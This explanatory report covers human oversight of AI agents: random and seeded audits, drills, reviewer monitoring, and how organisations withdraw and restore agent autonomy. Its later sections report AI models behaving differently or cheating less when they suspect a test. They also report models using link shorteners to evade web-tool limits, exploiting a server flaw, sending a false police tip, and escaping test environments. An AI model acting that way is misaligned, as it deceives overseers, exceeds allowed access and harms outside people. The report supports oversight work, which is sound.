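An automated check does not tire, and in Anthropic's experiment its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But that 89 per cent applies to dangerous coding commands, not refunds. The shop would need its own check, perhaps a program that compares each refund with the order and the current returns policy. Someone would have to update it whenever the policy changed, or it would approve the same outdated refunds as the agent. People also remain the last resort, since auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated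 blocks.

Narrowing an agent's permissions requires the least attention from people. If the payment system enforces a £20 limit on refunds, it blocks a mistaken £45 refund without anyone having to notice the mistake. Anthropic uses fixed limits alongside its check. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. But a £20 limit doesn't stop a mistaken £15 refund, and staff still have to decide on refunds above the limit.

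Stopping the agent is safest when the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. For faults that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the process.

A refund can usually wait a day, but if the agent is stopped for long, staff have to process refunds by hand. If the shop receives 5,000 requests a month and each takes four minutes, that is about 330 hours of work, or more than two full-time jobs. Approving the agent's proposals at one minute each would take only about 83 hours, but staff who work that fast may be approving amounts without working them out.

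Asking staff to do both is difficult because it adds to their workload. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The shop could limit the burden by having staff decide only a few cases of each kind before they see the agent's answer, and by giving them practice before the agent is demoted and they need it.

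After the returns policy changed, the manager could have combined several of these fallbacks. Stopping payments for a day would have given staff time to find out which refunds the new rules affected. The agent could then have resumed paying the unaffected kinds under a lower ceiling, while people who knew the new policy decided the rest. Staff would have had fewer cases to examine than if they had to approve every refund, and more reason to examine each one.

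## What keeps people calibrated to agents they seldom check?

Organisations check less of an agent's work when they trust it, so they learn least about the agents they rely on most. If an agent handling refunds gets 1 per cent of them wrong and staff audit a random 5 per cent, one refund in 2,000 is both wrong and audited (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). Staff will therefore audit their first wrong refund after 2,000 refunds on average, and by then about 19 other wrong refunds will have gone out without being checked.

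| Share of refunds audited | Average number of refunds until staff see an error | Wrong refunds missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 500 | 4 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 19 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99 |

Luck can make the wait much longer. After 2,000 refunds with 5 per cent audited, there is still a 37 per cent chance that staff have seen no error. With a better agent that fails only 0.1 per cent of the time, the average wait rises to 20,000 refunds, or more than three years at 500 a month.

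The precision of the shop's estimate of the agent's error rate depends more on the number of refunds it audits than on the share. If the shop's volume grows tenfold, it can cut the share from 5 to 0.5 per cent and learn as much each month as before. But if the agent gets worse, ten times as many wrong refunds will go out before the shop notices.

### Random audits

Baxi's scheme for agents that spend money reverses the usual pattern by auditing agents with more authority more often. At each time step, the chance that Baxi's system audits an agent is:

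p_audit = 1 − e^(−μₖ × t)

Here t is the time since the last audit, and μₖ sets how intensively the system audits agents at permission tier k. Higher tiers have a higher μₖ. An agent that fails an audit drops immediately to the tier its new scores support.

Suppose μₖ is 0.01 and the system makes one random draw a day. The chance of an audit is 1 per cent on the first day after the previous audit, 9.5 per cent on the tenth and 26 per cent on the thirtieth. Audits come every 12.5 days on average, and the chance of a 30-day gap is under 1 per cent. A constant daily chance of 8 per cent would give the same average but an 8 per cent chance of a 30-day gap. The rising probability makes long gaps rarer while keeping the date hard to predict.

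The formula is meaningful only with a fixed time step. If μₖ stayed the same but draws happened every hour, the average gap would shrink to about two and a half days.

Baxi's audits give the agent new tests rather than reviewing its past work, so they refresh the evidence about the agent but show staff none of its everyday mistakes. The shop could use the same formula to choose the days when someone checks a batch of real refunds, with a separate schedule for each kind of refund so that gift cards are not forgotten.

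An audit can also test the people who oversee an agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff still understand the research that AI has produced for them. If they don't understand 25 per cent of it, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one example. If 1 per cent of an agent's refunds are wrong, it would take 459 audits to have the same chance of finding one. A widespread loss of understanding therefore takes far fewer audits to detect than a rare error. A manager could ask a supervisor to explain a few recent refunds and to say which kinds the agent is likely to get wrong.

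The shop can learn more from each check by choosing cases deliberately. In the earlier example, the agent's error rate was 5.5 per cent for damaged goods and 0.5 per cent for late parcels. Damaged goods made up a fifth of all refunds, so 100 random checks would show staff an average of 1.5 errors, while splitting the checks equally between the two kinds would show them three. The shop must then weight the results by how common each kind is, or it will conclude that the agent fails 3 per cent of the time instead of 1.5.

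Auditing only the suspicious cases would hide new weaknesses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* allows using automated signals to pick some audits but recommends selecting a portion at random, or at random within each unit of the organisation, so that trends remain visible.

A second AI model could check every refund at little cost, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an agent acting as a judge can also drift, so people would still have to check a sample of its verdicts. They would also see fewer errors themselves, and the shop could end up with an excellent record of the agent's performance without its supervisors knowing what the record contains.

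### Seeded checks

A seeded check is a known error that someone places among real work to see whether the reviewer notices it. Hsu and colleagues suggest a version for financial firms in which the system periodically proposes a wrong action and intercepts it before it takes effect. In the refund shop, a manager could insert a £45 refund for an order that cost £20. If a member of staff approves it, the payment system discards the refund and shows them the error.

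Suppose staff catch 16 of 20 seeded errors. That is 80 per cent, but with so few errors the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take around 250 seeded errors. Twenty are still enough to distinguish a working review from one that catches almost nothing, which is often what the manager needs to know.

The result also depends on how hard the seeds are. A refund larger than the order is easy to spot, while one that follows last year's returns policy is not. Real past errors with new names and amounts make better seeds than invented ones. The manager should also count wrongly rejected refunds, because someone who rejects everything will catch every seed.

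Seeds can show people errors they would otherwise almost never see. One seed per person each quarter would show everyone a weakness that each might otherwise encounter once in 80 months.

But seeding may raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because reviewers who meet more errors may stay more alert. If 1 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong, adding one seed to every 100 proposals roughly doubles the number of errors in the queue. The catch rate could then fall once the seeding stops. Reviewers may also think the agent is worse than it is, unless someone tells them afterwards which errors were planted. The seeds also need to be left out of the agent's track record, or they will make it look worse than it is. Hsu and colleagues offer the method as something to consider, so how much it improves review is still an open question.

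### Reminders and announced limits

Beggiato's drivers tended to forget warnings about problems they never encountered, so periodic reminders are an obvious remedy. A reminder could be a one-page list of the agent's known weaknesses, each with a recent example, that takes a few minutes to read. The evidence that it would work is indirect. Repeated knowledge tests may have reminded the new car owners of their system's limits, which is a reason to ask supervisors where the agent fails before showing them the list.

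An outdated reminder can also do harm. If an upgrade has fixed the agent's trouble with damaged goods, an old list will keep sending staff to check the wrong refunds. The list should name the model version it describes, and someone should revise it from the latest audits.

The agent can also announce a limit when it reaches one. In Nkusi's simulator studies, drivers whose car had announced its limits reacted sooner to a later failure that came without warning, although the groups were not randomly assigned. People may remember a limit more easily when they learn it from a real case than when they read it in a list.

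Coding agents already stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

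Most of these stops reveal little about where the agent is unreliable. In 35 per cent of them, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 12 per cent it needed credentials or access. A user who supplies a missing password learns nothing about the agent's weaknesses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a request for help explain why the system cannot decide. That explanation could improve a supervisor's mental model of the agent. For example, "I can't tell whether the damage happened before delivery" is more useful than "Please approve".

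The agent cannot announce a limit that it fails to recognise. After many successful handovers, staff may assume that it will always ask when it is unsure. They can find out whether it does only by auditing refunds that it did not flag.

### Drills without the agent

None of these checks shows whether people could do the work if the agent disappeared. Zhang and colleagues propose testing this with an "unplug-the-agent" drill. Their framework for power grids has autonomy levels from A0 to A5, and an agent can keep A4 or A5 only if the operator periodically withdraws it and measures whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time scale. If the agent revises the grid's plan every 15 minutes, staff must be able to do the same, and they would fail the drill if they took an hour to produce a correct plan.

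Grid operators already rehearse equipment failures, and the drill would have them rehearse working without an agent in the same way. Zhang and colleagues propose it because staff can lose the ability to take over even while every measure of the agent's performance stays good. The proposal has not yet been tested on a working grid.

The refund shop could switch its agent off for half a day as a drill. At 5,000 refunds a month, about 120 requests would arrive in that time. At four minutes each, that is eight hours of work, so two people would need the full four hours to clear them. The drill would show whether the shop has enough trained staff and whether they remember the rules. Someone should check the refund amounts afterwards, because speed can return before quality, as it did among the microsurgery students.

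A drill on a quiet morning with a week's notice will make staff look better prepared than they are, because they will read up on the policy and the manager will put the most experienced colleague on duty. Zhang and colleagues want drill records from rare conditions before an agent reaches A5, the highest level. For the shop, this might mean a drill with a batch of old fraud cases, which staff can work through on paper without delaying customers.

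A drill also gives staff practice, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats as "a control to be scheduled, not a by-product to be hoped for". But drills mostly exercise the ability to do the work. Noticing a wrong proposal among many right ones is a separate skill that needs seeded checks.

### Watching the reviewers

Audits and drills happen occasionally, but approval software can record how people review every day. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, propose tracking how long each reviewer takes to decide and how often they reject a proposal or open the evidence behind it. Their system turns an agent's repeated tasks into fast scripts, and automated checks can admit new scripts without a person present. If reviewers of one kind of task approve within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the system suspends unattended admission for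 that kind of task but does not stop all unattended work. Weber and Taneja have not tested this rule.

In their September 2026 draft, Hsu and colleagues use similar signals to determine an agent's actual autonomy level. In T2, the third of their five tiers, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, the firm must classify the agent as T3, a more autonomous tier, regardless of the software settings. This prevents the firm from claiming human oversight that people aren't providing.

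A lower payment ceiling or fewer approval requests would make more sense than lowering the agent's autonomy. Lowering its autonomy wouldn't solve this problem, because it would send even more proposals to the same inattentive reviewers.

The rejection rate also becomes less informative as the agent improves. The table gives the chance that a good reviewer, who catches 80 per cent of errors and never rejects a correct proposal, will reject nothing all quarter:

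| Proposals reviewed in the quarter | Agent wrong 1% of the time | Agent wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 92% |
| 500 | 2% | 67% |
| 2,000 | Under 0.1% | 20% |

A quarter without a rejection is suspicious after 500 proposals from the weaker agent, but quite normal after 500 from the better one. Decision times are also hard to interpret without knowing what was reviewed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers software that people create by instructing an AI, recommends quick review for routine updates and closer scrutiny for changes to features such as logins and encryption. Under that advice, a five-second approval is fine for a routine update but alarming for a change to encryption.

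Reviewers can also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing. They can wait 20 seconds before clicking, open the evidence and look at something else, or reject one harmless refund each quarter. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* leaves to future studies the question of whether developers will find ways around review measures. Seeded checks are harder to fake because the reviewer has to find the error, although colleagues can warn each other or recognise the seeds by an odd order number.

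Constant measurement also burdens the people it covers. A clerk who knows the software times every decision may rush easy cases to make time for hard ones, or avoid asking a colleague for help. Individual scores are often too imprecise to justify that burden. If one person catches three of four seeded errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. Pooling four checks from each of five people gives the manager 20 results and a usable estimate for the team, without a misleading ranking of its members. It seems better to use the daily signals to decide when to run a seeded check than to judge anyone by them.

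### What experienced users do

In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

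Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That would be consistent with better calibration, since someone who knows where an agent tends to go wrong can ignore the easy steps and interrupt at the risky ones. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Habit could produce the same figures. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have got tired of the prompts and switched them off. People who approve every step have less need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it happens, so interruptions would rise as more users stopped approving each step, even if nobody's judgement had improved.

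The change of mode may not explain the whole rise in interruptions. By a rough calculation, a move from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions without approval would raise interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns only if users interrupted 21 per cent of turns in those sessions and 1 per cent in the others, which is a large difference. This assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns and that interruption rates within each mode stay constant. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

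The users who reached 750 sessions had chosen to keep using the product, so they may have been different from the start. To separate calibration from habit, researchers would need to know whether people interrupt mainly when the agent is making a mistake. The study counts interruptions but does not measure this. The second most common reason for interrupting, at 17 per cent, was that Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

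The people in the study also use an agent constantly. Even if 750 sessions improve a developer's judgement, a supervisor who looks at 25 refunds a month gets far less practice. And code is unusually easy to check, because a developer can run it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking a result requires as much expertise as producing it.

### Does an agent behave the same when nobody checks?

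An audit is useful only if the work it examines resembles the rest of what the agent does. An agent that misreads a company's returns policy will usually misread it in a test too, but one that takes shortcuts might avoid them when it recognises a test. Its audit record would then look better than its everyday work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.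 In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. But in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked Mythos's suspicion of a test to a specific choice it made, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made Mythos look better or worse, or by how much.

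A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat far less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single test environment. If the refund agent had a similar gap, a test that it recognised would understate its cheating almost fivefold.

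More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated work inside an AI laboratory. When asked, the four models it studied could tell tests from real use, but not reliably when the test was this realistic. Those models are older than Fable 5.2, so the same realism may no longer be enough to hide a test.

For routine work, a simpler option is for the shop to wait until the agent has paid refunds before choosing which to audit. Even if the agent has information that staff check 5 per cent, it can't predict which ones, so it can't behave well only on those. This works if the selection stays random and the agent can't influence it, and if staff compare each selected refund with the order and payment records instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

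The shop can then compare these audits with its tests. If the agent fails 10 of 1,000 replayed refunds but 30 of 1,000 randomly audited live ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The live cases may be harder or the payment software may have changed, so the gap doesn't prove that the agent recognised the tests. Until someone finds the cause, the manager should use the live failure rate to decide how much the agent may do alone.

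## How has autonomy been withdrawn in practice, and how is it restored?

Organisations rarely publish how they took autonomy back from an AI system. The best-documented recent cases come from an AI company's own tests, a fleet of driverless cars and a group of banks.

### Anthropic's models on the live internet

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

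Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed other incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

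The company had already withdrawn autonomy in a narrower area that summer. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause did not cover ordinary web tasks like the one that led to the police tip.

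The UK's AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When this was still standard, the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

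Finding the incidents took longer than responding to them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts but overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth break-in in that set, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up nothing else as serious. The January break-in was on record for about seven months before Anthropic found it, and a failure can't lead to a demotion until someone finds it.

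### Waymo's cars on freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo says the incident at the closure involved no injuries or collisions.

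The DMV issued its November order in response to "recurring incursions" into construction zones, a finding quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The order came after an attempt to restore freeway rides had failed. Waymo had paused them in May for the same reason, reported more than a dozen incursions to the federal government in June, and resumed the rides later in the year. The DMV noted that the problem persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

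The DMV's order could still be reasonable even though, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average over all the company's driverless miles, and a car can be very safe on average while handling closures badly. The order restricted freeway driving but not city rides.

### Banks that reacted to other companies' failures

Several large and mid-sized US banks have narrowed what their AI agents may do, according to *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. Experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and gained access to systems at several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and banks responded by examining their own systems.

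Some banks now separate agents from critical systems, give them fewer credentials and limit how long they can keep working. They also keep passwords out of the agents' reach and plan how to carry on if they have to shut an agent down. These details come from unnamed sources, in some cases only one, so they show the kinds of change banks are making but not how common each is.

| | Anthropic, October | Waymo, November | US banks, November |
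|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unintended actions on real websites | Repeated failures in construction zones, and an attempt to pass police | Failures at other companies |
| Who decided | Anthropic | The DMV in California; Waymo in its other markets | The banks |
| What ended | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Driverless freeway rides | Some access, some credentials and long unattended runs |
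| What stayed | Evaluations that don't need live access | City rides, and freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel | Work within the narrower limits |
| Delay | 81 days from the false tip to telling the police | Six days from the closure incident to the order | No failure of their own to detect |
| Route back | For outside testers, a reliable way to detect and halt runs that exceed their scope | Proof that the cars handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards | Probably none, since most changes look like permanent standards |

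People probably noticed Waymo's failures sooner because they happened in front of police officers and other drivers. The Philadelphia police received the false tip directly, but it looked like spam. An organisation that relies on outsiders to report its agent's mistakes will miss the ones that look like everyday nuisances.

### Which triggers do the cases support?

Failures led to the Anthropic and Waymo withdrawals, but Anthropic had made an earlier change because the stakes were rising. In April 2026 its security team began cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its use of agents had outgrown its access controls.

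The Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts during the pandemic is still a better example of changed conditions than any of these. The banks do not fit any of the four triggers neatly. Their agents had not failed, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the agents or their work had changed, but the banks had learned what similar agents could do. A serious failure by a comparable agent elsewhere could be a useful fifth trigger. It should prompt a review before any demotion, since an organisation's own agent may not have the same fault.

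None of these withdrawals resulted from disuse. The closest case is Anthropic's retirement of old infrastructure configurations, which did not withdraw authority from an agent. This is weak evidence of how often unused permissions lapse, because an uneventful expiry is rarely reported.

### When the law requires a stop

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also inform the system's provider and the authorities. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but the rule would not normally cover an AI agent that handles refunds.

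The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this duty applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so an organisation needs to check which timetable is in force. Article 26 sets no failure rate that requires suspension and no test for resuming use, so an organisation covered by it needs its own rules for both.

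### What an agent must show to regain autonomy

After an agent is demoted in a skill, Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* requires it to pass the full promotion test for that skill again and to receive a new authorisation from a person. Improved metrics alone do not restore the earlier authorisation.

The condition that an agent needs fewer corrections than three windows earlier can hold back a repaired agent as well as a flawless one. Suppose the correction rate was 8 per cent before the repair and has been 1 per cent in every window since. The agent passes in the first three windows after the repair, because each is compared with a window before it. It fails in the fourth, because its rate is still 1 per cent and so was the rate three windows earlier. A careful manager who waits for more evidence could therefore lose the chance to restore the agent's autonomy. Requiring a rate below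 a fixed ceiling for several windows in a row would avoid this.

Bara also applies the ordinary promotion rule, which requires three, five or eight cycles, depending on the level. Errors are allowed during those cycles if the error rate stays below the limit for that level and no error is critical. Someone must also confirm that the team has enough people for the checks that the higher level requires. With two-week cycles, an agent that drops from the highest tier to the one below needs at least 16 weeks to return.

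Counting cycles works poorly for rare tasks. A shop with 40 gift-card refunds a year handles about 12 in eight two-week cycles. Even if all 12 were correct, the agent's true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The rule needs a minimum number of checked cases as well as a minimum time.

### Testing the repair or the whole task

Testing the repaired fault is quick and shows whether the repair worked. After the shop gives its agent the new returns policy, staff could test it on 60 stored cases that the change affects. If the agent gets them all right, it has probably stopped applying the old rules.

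Those 60 cases would not reveal new faults caused by the repair. If the longer instructions raised the agent's error rate on late parcels from 0.5 to 2 per cent, staff should expect about six errors in 300 late-parcel cases instead of one or two. It makes sense to run both tests, with most of the effort on the repaired fault and a broader sample to catch side effects.

California's conditions are similarly broad, requiring Waymo to show that its cars can handle emergency vehicles and other hazards as well as construction zones. This seems sensible, because a test limited to construction zones would not have covered the incident with the highway patrol.

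The cause may also lie outside the agent. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported on 30 July, the prompts said that Claude had no internet access when it did, which may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Before tests resumed, Anthropic asked outside testers to verify that each environment was sealed and to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still sets a clear limit if someone leaves a connection open and the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.

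The people who approve the return of autonomy can make mistakes. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the environments in which it trains models by rewarding success for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each had to be repaired and recertified before further use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

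### Gathering evidence while the agent is restricted

One advantage of demoting an agent to a level where staff approve every proposal is that each case adds to the evidence. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent below full autonomy still produces drafts, and a person reviews each one before it takes effect. The reviewers' corrections also influence the agent's later answers within hours, so the agent may improve during the test, and the most recent windows are the best guide to how it will perform.

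For a shop with 500 refunds a month, a return could go through four stages:

| What the agent does | What staff check | Time to check 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Works through stored cases, with payments disconnected | Every answer | About a day |
| Proposes live refunds | Every proposal | 18 days |
| Pays refunds up to £20 alone, about 200 a month | Half the payments | 3 months |
| Pays refunds up to £50 alone | 5 per cent of payments | 12 months |

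The shop collects evidence 20 times as fast while staff approve every live refund as it does after full autonomy returns, so it should collect most of it before letting the agent pay refunds on its own. The £20 stage can be shorter because it is meant to reveal problems that appear only when nobody approves the payment first.

Anthropic resumed its own work in stages, according to risk. By the end of August, its internal cybersecurity evaluations were running again with a real-time monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the paused training had also resumed. Some high-risk training environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending a better monitor.

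Fixes for rare faults need to be checked with staged tests. If Waymo's cars mishandled one construction closure in 500, it would take about 1,500 closures without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fix had lowered the rate. Specialists at the wheel might need a long time to encounter that many on real freeways. Testing with artificial closures on a track is faster, and Paoletto notes that Waymo already uses closed-course trials when it expands, but real closures can differ from anything its engineers thought to build. If a specialist grabs the wheel before the car enters a closure, Waymo should count that as a failure even though nothing happened.

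A failed restoration should also raise the standard for the next one. Suppose a company thinks a repair has an 80 per cent chance of removing a fault completely, and that otherwise the agent will still fail in 1 per cent of relevant cases. After 100 relevant cases without a failure, the chance that the repair didn't work is about 8 per cent. If an earlier repair has failed and the company gives the new one only a 50 per cent chance, it needs about 240 such cases to be equally confident.

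### Why staff might hide failures

Demoting an agent creates work for the same people who report its failures. Approving every proposal again would take the shop's staff about 83 hours a month. A clerk who finds one more wrong refund may therefore be tempted to correct it without reporting it, or to decide that it was the customer's fault.

Such omissions would weaken the failure trigger. If staff reported only half the failures of an agent that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, the rule of four failures in 100 would demote it after almost 1,600 checked refunds instead of 280.

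Bara wants teams to treat demotion as a routine decision that carries no stigma. In the paper's invented example, a developer admits to using an AI-written file without the required review. The team discusses the lapse without blame and adds a visual indicator to its task board. Bara concedes that teams will get around the rules if their organisation rewards speed over correctness.

Even if nobody blames the staff, demoting the agent gives them extra work, so the manager should also bring in temporary help or postpone other tasks. Limiting the demotion to one kind of refund also gives staff less reason to hide errors. Someone outside the team should choose and check a random sample of refunds, so that finding errors doesn't depend on the team reporting them. If the audits keep finding errors that staff handled but didn't report, the manager knows that the reported error rate is too low.

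### The cost of leaving restrictions in place

A manager who restores an agent's autonomy too early may have to explain the next failure, while few people will ask about the benefits lost by waiting. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. A freeway ban on Waymo could cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. The 82 per cent figure doesn't show whether human drivers crash more often on freeways, because it combines all of Waymo's driverless miles.

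Restrictions on testing have drawbacks too. Anthropic acknowledges that some evaluations may need internet access. Tests without it may also be easier for a model to recognise as tests, which would make them less informative.

For the refund shop, the cost of waiting is easier to estimate. At £15 an hour, having staff approve 5,000 refunds a month costs about £1,250. Suppose each wrong refund loses £30 and staff catch 80 per cent of them. If the agent gets 3 per cent of refunds wrong, staff approval saves about £3,600 a month. If a repair cuts that to 1 per cent, approval saves only £1,200, slightly less than it costs.

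A demotion should therefore come with a written condition for restoring the agent's autonomy and a date for review. On that date, the manager would have to restore the autonomy, extend the restriction and record why, or make the restriction permanent. A permanent restriction can be right if a task is so rare or dangerous that the agent could never gather enough evidence that it can do the task alone. Staff should not have to reconsider such a case every month.
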